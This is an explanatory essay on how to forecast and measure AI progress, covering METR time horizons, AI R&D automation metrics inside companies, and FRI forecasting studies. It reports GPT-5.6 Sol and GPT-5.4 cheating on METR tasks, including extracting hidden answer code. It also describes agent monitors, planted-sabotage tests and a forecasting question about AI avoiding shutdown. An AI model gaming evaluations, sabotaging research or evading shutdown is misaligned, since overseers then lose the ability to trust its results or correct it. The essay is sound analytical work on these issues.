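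Errors that affect every model alike do little harm to the trend. If every horizon were too long by a factor of 2, the whole curve would sit one doubling too high, but its slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. (The author writes under a pseudonym and had AI write nearly all the code.) The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That shift equals about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the 131-day rate, so a trend with a sound slope can still give a date that is months off.

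ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would affect the slope. If METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and progress would be faster.

Changes to the tasks do affect the slope. With METR's old task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. That interval includes the long-run figure of about 196 days, so the evidence for a speed-up was inconclusive. With the new suite, the estimate fell to 131 days and the interval to 107–161, which excludes the long-run figure. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test, though it is hard to tell how much.

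The doublings may not be equally hard to achieve either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all models, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. METR put the first GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60, so some of the growth since 2023 came from crossing this easy range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

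Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree does for temperature. A horizon that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 hours accelerates when measured in hours but grows steadily when measured in doublings, so whether AI is "speeding up" depends on the scale. The forecast has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the scale on which to draw a straight line. METR defends its choice by showing that an exponential curve fitted the data far better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released up to March 2025. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic scale to forecast the next doubling or two, but a much weaker reason to use it for the tenth.

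### What cheating does to a horizon

In June 2026, the scoring rule became a larger source of uncertainty than all of these. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

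A tester can treat such a run in three ways, and the resulting horizons have almost nothing in common.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hole in the test is also a skill, and a worrying one. Excluding these runs is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

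The highest and lowest of the three values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Under one rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was level with a model from February, and under another it had already passed the one-month mark. METR considered none of the values robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable, but it meant interpreting the model using the trend that the measurement was supposed to extend.

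The problem seems to be growing. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, that the earlier model's horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counted as success. The scoring rule changed the result by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by a factor of at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Benchmarks that fill up

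An ordinary benchmark reports the share of questions a model answers correctly, which responds strongly to changes in ability only in the middle of its range. In an item-response model, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. On a 100-question benchmark, the second gain is three questions, which luck or a few faulty answer keys could produce. If scores approach the maximum within a year, forecasters get too few results from the useful part of the scale to distinguish a lasting change in the pace of progress from one unusually good model.

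*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2027, let alone 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge those systems. Task length avoids this problem because it has no maximum, so a forecaster can talk about a 1,000-hour task before anyone has written one.

Measuring a model still requires suitable tasks, however, and METR's suite also became saturated. METR published the method in March 2025 and enlarged the suite in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering the months to February, already called the enlarged version nearly saturated. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, was the last model on that version of the chart. METR had also skipped or delayed several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the series had gaps even before it stopped.

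Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one breaks the series unless someone links the old and new results. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. For the years before 2023, METR had to keep the old values and attach them to the new ones. The usual remedy is to run both tests on the same models and measure the difference. METR did this when it also changed its testing software, and the old and new software gave broadly similar horizons on the same tasks, so it could attribute most of the changes to the tasks and to chance. This works only while the old models are available, which is a good reason for companies to keep giving testers access to them.

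For several months in 2026, forecasters had no reliable new time horizons for the strongest models and had to estimate them from other scores. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate extends the five-point rule well beyond the models it was derived from, and Naam complains that models' success on real work inside AI companies lags far behind such figures.

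METR replaced its task suite in November. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This growth is clearest where a program can check the answer. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

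Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks graded by human reviewers. These grades have no unit that can double, so for these tasks METR has something closer to a series of thresholds than a curve that anyone could extrapolate by 3.8 doublings.

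## The case for measuring work inside AI companies

Test tasks become harder to write and grade as they more closely resemble real research, so some researchers would measure the real research instead. They expect the earliest signs of a sudden jump in AI progress to appear in how AI companies do their own work.

The jump they have in mind comes from a feedback loop. If AI systems could do most of the work of building AI, a company could run many copies of an automated researcher day and night, and use the resulting improvements to build better ones. Any lead time estimated from the earlier pace of progress would then be too long.

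Outsiders who test released models would be late to see AI speeding up a company's own development, because the company can use a model in its research long before releasing it. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

Public tests also cover too little of the work of AI research and development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning a small language model, which a benchmark can include, with running five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly acknowledges that public benchmarks show what models can do, but only evidence from inside companies can show how much those models speed up AI development.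 CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that the existing evidence was insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI research and that almost all of it depended on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Counting AI-written code

Code is the easiest thing to count inside a company. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has said that AI generates half of its new code.

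These figures rise early because coding is one of the easier parts of the job to automate. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering tasks easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research.

How much AI coding speeds up research depends on the rest of researchers' work. Suppose writing code takes 40% of their time and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64 of the original time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic running into it: as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint.

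The same arithmetic makes the last stretch of automation dangerous. If 90% of the work becomes instant, research can be at most 10 times as fast. If AI then takes over the remaining 10%, that limit disappears and progress depends on other things, such as the supply of computing power, yet the measured share of automated work would rise by only ten percentage points.

### Fourteen metrics for research inside companies

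*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, chosen to cover more than code, and rates how feasible each is to collect and how commercially sensitive it would be to share.

| Type | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| | AI, people and mixed teams compared | Moderate | Low to moderate |
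| | Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational data | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
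| | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational data | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| | Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

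Benchmark scores and staff opinion are the two metrics with low sensitivity, and outsiders can often obtain benchmark scores anyway. Companies have more reason to withhold the figures from which outsiders would learn the most about how the work is done.

Of the experiments, measuring compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress directly. If a company needs half as much compute this year as last to reach a fixed score, its efficiency has doubled. If next year it needs only a quarter of this year's compute, its efficiency has quadrupled, and progress on a logarithmic scale has become twice as fast. Automated research should produce a large and sustained acceleration of this kind. The company can calculate efficiency from existing training runs, though accurate estimates may require training extra models that it has no other use for.

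Larger training runs can also speed up measured gains in efficiency, even without automation. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale but 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. A company could therefore record a faster gain in efficiency just by buying more chips.

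Surveys need little more than a questionnaire and a regular date, but people judge their own productivity badly. Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. METR (2026) had already called an earlier staff survey weak evidence. A survey about specific decisions may be more useful. The company could attach a short form to the approval of each large training run, recording whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted unchanged. A rise in AI's part in these decisions would mean both more automation and more need for supervision, since mistakes in them are expensive. Researchers who want credit for their own judgement may understate the AI's part.

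Operational data come from the work itself. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time, with AI sorting their on-screen activity into categories. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time directing and checking AI systems, automation has probably advanced. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* However, time records miss thinking done away from a screen and change when a company changes its priorities, and employees may object to the software.

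Organisational data are often the cheapest, because companies already keep accounts and staff lists. One metric is the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending

As AI replaces labour, compute's share of an AI company's spending should rise. But the share can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so that compute's share is 80%. If it then spends $10 billion more on a larger training run, the share rises to 90% although nobody's work has changed. Chan and colleagues would therefore also look at how the company divides its compute between uses. If the extra compute goes to running models for the company's own researchers, automation is the better explanation for the rise.

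Headcount is harder to interpret. Fewer researchers would suggest that AI has replaced some of them, but a company might hire more researchers until shortly before full automation, because people can become more valuable as AI improves, until it can do the work without them. The mix of recruits may change sooner. Business Today reports that junior recruits make up 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring, down from 27%, which fits the view that AI now does much entry-level work.

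### The oversight gap

Several of these metrics concern oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both amounts from *oversight capacity*, which is how much oversight the company could provide if it chose to.

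Suppose AI agents produce work that needs 100 hours of expert review a week. The company's reviewers could provide 120 hours, but a deadline is close and they provide only 90, leaving a gap of 10 hours. A year later, the agents' work needs 300 hours of review a week. Better tools have raised the reviewers' capacity to the equivalent of 250 hours, and they use all of it. The company now does nearly three times as much oversight, but the gap has grown to 50 hours.

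Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them more continuously than human employees would accept. But agents also produce more work to check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes. If progress speeds up, each decision may also matter more.

Anthropic's published figures show how much work there is to measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, or over 21,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50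 of these reach a human.

Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the automated reviewers work, which the planted-sabotage experiment could help to measure. Testers would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a closed copy of the company's working environment and count how many attempts the monitors caught. The experiment would not measure how often models attempt sabotage without instructions, and a good copy of the environment is expensive to build.

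Counts of real incidents have the opposite weakness. A company that improves its monitoring will find more attempts, while one that barely monitors will report almost none.

Data on human interventions are ambiguous for a similar reason. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. A fall in that share could mean that agents need less help or that researchers have stopped watching. Tracking defects in the finished work would help distinguish these explanations. If interventions fell and defects did not rise, the agents would probably have improved, provided reviewers checked the work equally carefully throughout. Less careful reviewers would find fewer defects even if the work had not improved.

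### Epoch's list of research tasks

Measuring what share of AI research is automated requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The job closest to an AI researcher's has only 15 tasks, and they are too general to be useful. The first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

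In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed a more detailed list for AI research alone, with over 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running systems, analysing results and communicating them. The "run" category, for example, includes watching a training run, catching problems as they emerge and restoring the run to a healthy state. Epoch split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

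Its staff then rated each task according to how far they thought current AI systems automated it.

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of a task that a human mostly does |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, with human supervision and approval |
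| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

With a list like this, forecasters can see which tasks a rising benchmark score bears on and which tasks nobody is measuring. The list also gives researchers at different companies the same categories for surveys and usage records.

Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. Some tasks may never need automating. For example, human researchers write memos for each other, but AI systems might share results in some other way. AI systems might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, which is a harder problem because a list of human tasks would miss the change.

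### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied Epoch's scale to its own work and published the results in September 2026 as the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It labels the levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". Claude "led" under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by August. No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5 by then.

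The rise from 1% to 26% looks dramatic partly because the measure counts only work that crosses one threshold. Suppose a company has 100 equally important tasks, all at AL3, and 26 of them move up to AL4. The share that AI leads goes from zero to 26%, but the average level rises only from 3 to 3.26. The average would probably give earlier warning, because it would also rise as tasks approached the threshold.

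The headline share is also hard to extrapolate. If it rose by another 25 points in the next six months, it would reach 51% in February 2027. If its log-odds instead rose by as much as before, it would reach about 92%. The gap between these forecasts comes from the choice of scale, and both assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones AI already leads.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and states that its own models made the ratings. Using models as raters makes the index easy to repeat, since a model can read far more records than a panel of employees could. But a model may judge the work of similar models too generously. The records may also overstate AI's contribution, because agents record nearly everything they do, while a human researcher's best idea may appear only as one line in a message.

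The 1% figure for February limits how often the rater could have mistaken collaboration for leadership, provided much of the work was already collaborative that month. This argument holds only if the same model rated both months. A different model could have raised the August figure by judging differently, so Anthropic would need to re-rate old records whenever it changed models. It could also have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and publish how often their ratings matched the model's.

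### Comparable figures from other companies

OpenAI published the nearest equivalent in the same month as Anthropic's index, with measurements of its research organisation up to August. It also used Epoch's task categories, but it sorted coding agents' output by type of work and did not rate how far AI had automated each type. OpenAI found that agents' work had grown in every category since January, with a notable rise in technical help and monitoring. The release has no figure equivalent to Anthropic's 26%.

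The two companies' figures for agent hours are closer. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June 2026, and by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, agent hours passed human hours in March. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as those employees.

Even this comparison is rough. Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human. If the six-fold figure includes waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 times as many hours as their users. The companies would have to agree on how to count agent hours before anyone could say which was further ahead.

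Anthropic has called on other leading developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Google has disclosed a figure for AI-written code, which is a much narrower measure. In September, no other developer appeared to have published a rating of its research on Epoch's scale.

### Inside measures and the six criteria

Chan and colleagues admit that many of their metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. An index of automation cannot warn that AI is about to start leading research, but it might still warn of the faster progress that could follow. The reporting delay can be short. Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September, and OpenAI's report came out about three weeks after its last data. Benchmarks of research ability give more notice, but they are a less certain guide to what will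 happen in practice.

Each measure has poor specificity on its own. Agent hours, capital share and AI-written code can all rise without research speeding up. For example, OpenAI recorded more experiments per active researcher in August than in any month since January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown substantially.

Collecting the data takes little effort where a company already keeps accounts or logs, and much more where it has to label defects or build a monitoring system. Even a precise figure can change when the activity it measures does not. OpenAI values the median researcher's use of agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day, based on the prices it charges customers, so a price cut would lower the figure even if use stayed the same. Its data also omit some agent activity because its tools change so quickly.

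The most serious weakness of measurement inside AI companies is its lack of independence. A company might understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to attract investors and recruits. Outside review helps, and Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators, but the public may still not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

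Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets but could hide one company pulling ahead of the others, which is what people most need to see. If five companies used agents equally and one doubled its use while the others stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%.

The remaining criterion is that an indicator should distinguish between hypotheses. Some people expect automation to make research much faster, and others expect it to run into a bottleneck, such as human judgement or compute. Both groups expect AI to write more code and work more hours, so increases in those figures are weak evidence for either view, with a likelihood ratio near 1. The groups disagree about the tasks that AI automates last. If AI began to lead the choice of research directions and overall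 progress did not speed up, that would be evidence for a bottleneck in compute rather than in human judgement.

OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. This is consistent with people remaining the bottleneck, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI measures output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. An agent might use thousands of tokens to repair a program and a few dozen to recommend which of two projects to cancel, so AI could take over most planning while planning's share of tokens hardly changed. Epoch's ratings, applied only to planning tasks, would be a better measure.

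## The case for indicators that separate rival forecasts

Few of the figures that AI companies publish would show that either side of a dispute about AI progress is wrong. People who favor indicators that separate rival forecasts therefore start by asking what each side expects to see, and they keep an indicator only if the answers differ.

Suppose one forecaster expects AI research to speed up sharply and another expects steady progress. The first might give a 90% chance that AI will write nearly all of a company's code next year, and the second an 80% chance. If it does, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. But suppose the first gives a 50% chance that AI will lead most research planning by then, and the second a 5% chance. If that happens, an undecided observer moves from 50% to 91% confidence in the speed-up. If it doesn't, the observer's confidence falls to 34%.

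More of the usual data may not lead rival forecasters to agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to find such indicators systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record of accurate predictions). Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the person's estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

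The interviewer then asked for events that might happen by a nearer date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They repeated this for a later date, such as 2050, and again for 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a chain of events in which each one changes the odds of the final outcome.

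FRI's staff turned the interview answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. To test the method, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

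### The value of information

That comparison needs a measure of how informative a question is. McCaslin and colleagues use the *value of information*, which is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Let p be the forecaster's present probability of the outcome and q the probability after hearing the answer. The size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

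This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the answer changes nothing, and it grows as q moves away from p. For a question about whether event c will happen,

value of information = P(c) × D(q if c happens, p) + P(not c) × D(q if c does not happen, p)

A question that would settle the outcome completely has the largest possible value, −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), which is the *entropy* of the outcome. Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared across people who start with very different probabilities.

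*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, another FRI study from 2024, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives figures for two typical forecasters. The worried forecaster has in mind an event that would be good news, and the sceptic one that would be bad news.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
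| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.029 | 0.0053 |
| Largest possible value | 0.562 | 0.056 |
| Share of the largest possible value | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the worried forecaster, the event would produce a change of 0.123 and its absence a change of 0.0057, so the value is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. The sceptic's question has a much smaller raw value because someone who starts at 1% has little uncertainty to remove, but relative to that uncertainty it is nearly twice as informative.

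The formula gives low scores to dramatic but improbable events. Suppose the same sceptic thinks an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the probability of catastrophe to 50%. A question about that event scores 2.9%, less than a third of the score for the event in the table, which triples the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe. FRI calls these improbable events "red flags" and keeps them apart from the questions most worth watching, though interviewees tended to propose them.

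A high-scoring question can still be too late to serve as an early warning. Of the questions that the eight superforecasters rated, the most informative, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The second, at 3.6%, asked about harms such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Either event would persuade many people, but only after some of the harm had happened. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored only 1.7%, but accountants could track it every quarter. It still scored higher than every popular question. The best of those, whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

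The scores measure how much a forecaster expects to learn from an event, so a forecaster with a mistaken picture of AI can give an irrelevant event a high score. The eight raters were all fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their judgements in a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions on a public forecasting site, opened part of the work to more people. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they had predicted.

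### What would bring worried and sceptical people together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The worried group were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists, recommended mainly by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants debated online and in moderated calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

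Neither group's forecasts changed much after the debate. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and half of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI among policymakers and the public rather than to the debate. Each group could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

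The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for near-term questions that might change people's minds. The question that would narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would take some comfort if several more years of progress passed without one.

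Even so, for the median pairing of a worried participant with a sceptic, the answer would narrow their disagreement by only 5.35% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A made-up example shows how a question can narrow a disagreement. A worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The worried person gives the METR finding a 50% chance, and would move to 35% if it occurred and 15% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it occurred and 0.5% if it didn't. Averaging the two people's odds with FRI's method, the geometric mean, gives the finding a 25% chance. The gap would then have a 25% chance of widening to 29.5 points and a 75% chance of narrowing to 14.5. The expected gap would be 18.25 points, about a quarter smaller than before.

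If both people had given the finding the same chance, the average gap would have stayed at 24 points. Each person's beliefs after the news must average out to their current beliefs, so widening after one answer would cancel any narrowing after the other. This holds for a gap measured in percentage points, as long as the worried person remains the more worried of the two. FRI's calculation uses a logarithmic scale. This is the strongest argument for asking about expectations before choosing an indicator, because people who give each reading the same probability can't expect the indicator to bring them closer on average.

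The example also shows that a finding of danger may widen a disagreement. The sceptic's estimate of the risk rises fivefold, but the worried person's rises by more percentage points.

Several things kept the real figure near 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that 2100 is a long way from 2030, and that a sceptic who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%. The two groups also interpret the same event differently. If an AI system resisted shutdown, a worried person would imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic would suspect that a trivial case had met the question's wording.

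The worried and sceptical groups both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. It is therefore unsurprising that questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did little to separate them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which doesn't help anyone design a measurement.

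The study is a poor guide to how well indicators could settle disputes about the near future. Participants considered one question at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprising answers together would have changed their forecasts. A dispute about whether AI research will speed up by 2028 should be easier to settle than one about extinction by 2100, because its outcome will be known within a few years.

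### An indicator for each dispute

Sarma and colleagues organise their indicators around nearer disputes of this kind.

| What to watch | The question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Results on reasoning problems designed to defeat memorisation | Can present methods achieve genuine reasoning, or do they face fundamental limits? |
| Share of AI research tasks substantially automated, and AI's contribution to new research directions | Could AI shorten the time that further progress takes? |
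| Productivity at different skill levels, depth of adoption, national productivity statistics | How far does economic change lag behind capability? |
| Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it | Does adding compute bring diminishing returns? |
| Results on tests relevant to national security | Are models moving from knowledge to the ability to carry out an operation? |

An indicator can address a disputed question and still give readings that fit both sides' forecasts. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the current economic evidence fits both sides. People have adopted AI unusually fast, but national statistics show little effect. That could mean that AI is being integrated slowly, or that a transformation is in its early years, since electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity.

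The reasoning indicator has already been partly tested. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited FrontierMath as a test on which models remained well below experts. In September, Epoch AI declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated. Yet that month Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, still maintained that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He objects that they lack a model of the world, sensory experience and the capacity to plan. Success in mathematics does little to answer that objection, so FrontierMath was never the right indicator for testing his view.

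Sarma and colleagues warn against treating any of these indicators as a tripwire with an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what they mean when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The researchers want indicators to give officials a shared vocabulary for regular assessments. They do say, however, that officials should revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research.

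### How both sides can absorb the same evidence

In July 2025, CSET gathered people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half to discuss the automation of AI research. They distinguished four ways it might go.

| Picture | Research done by AI | Pace of progress | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards all of it | Keeps accelerating | Shrinks towards nothing |
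| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stops short | Stays manageable | Continues in tasks that AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | Rises in existing tasks | May be very fast | Moves to new kinds of task |

AI's share of today's research tasks rises in all four pictures, so a rising share is weak evidence for any of them.

CSET's more troubling finding is that each side can explain away contrary evidence as temporary. If someone who expects slow progress points to models' trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can answer that the software tools are poor and that models will catch up once the tools improve. If the share of automated tasks rises rapidly, someone who expects slow progress can answer that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid automation would only bring research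 to the next obstacle sooner. CSET concludes that it may be difficult either to detect an *intelligence explosion*, a self-reinforcing surge in AI capability, or to rule one out in advance.

### Readings that would surprise each side

Explanations like these are easy to find after the data arrive, but harder to use if each side has to say beforehand what reading would surprise it.

People who expect an intelligence explosion would be surprised by a year in which AI led nearly all research tasks, including choosing research directions, while the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell no faster than before. They could blame a shortage of compute for experiments, but if they think a shortage could slow progress that much, they should lower their forecast now.

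A large enough speed-up would surprise someone who expects Amdahl's law to hold. If people still do a quarter of the original work at their old speed, the overall speed-up cannot exceed fourfold. A sustained sixfold speed-up would therefore mean that the estimate of human work was wrong or that the bottleneck had gone. The expanding-pie view would be hard to defend if AI took over new kinds of research task as soon as they appeared, leaving people with nothing new to do while progress continued.

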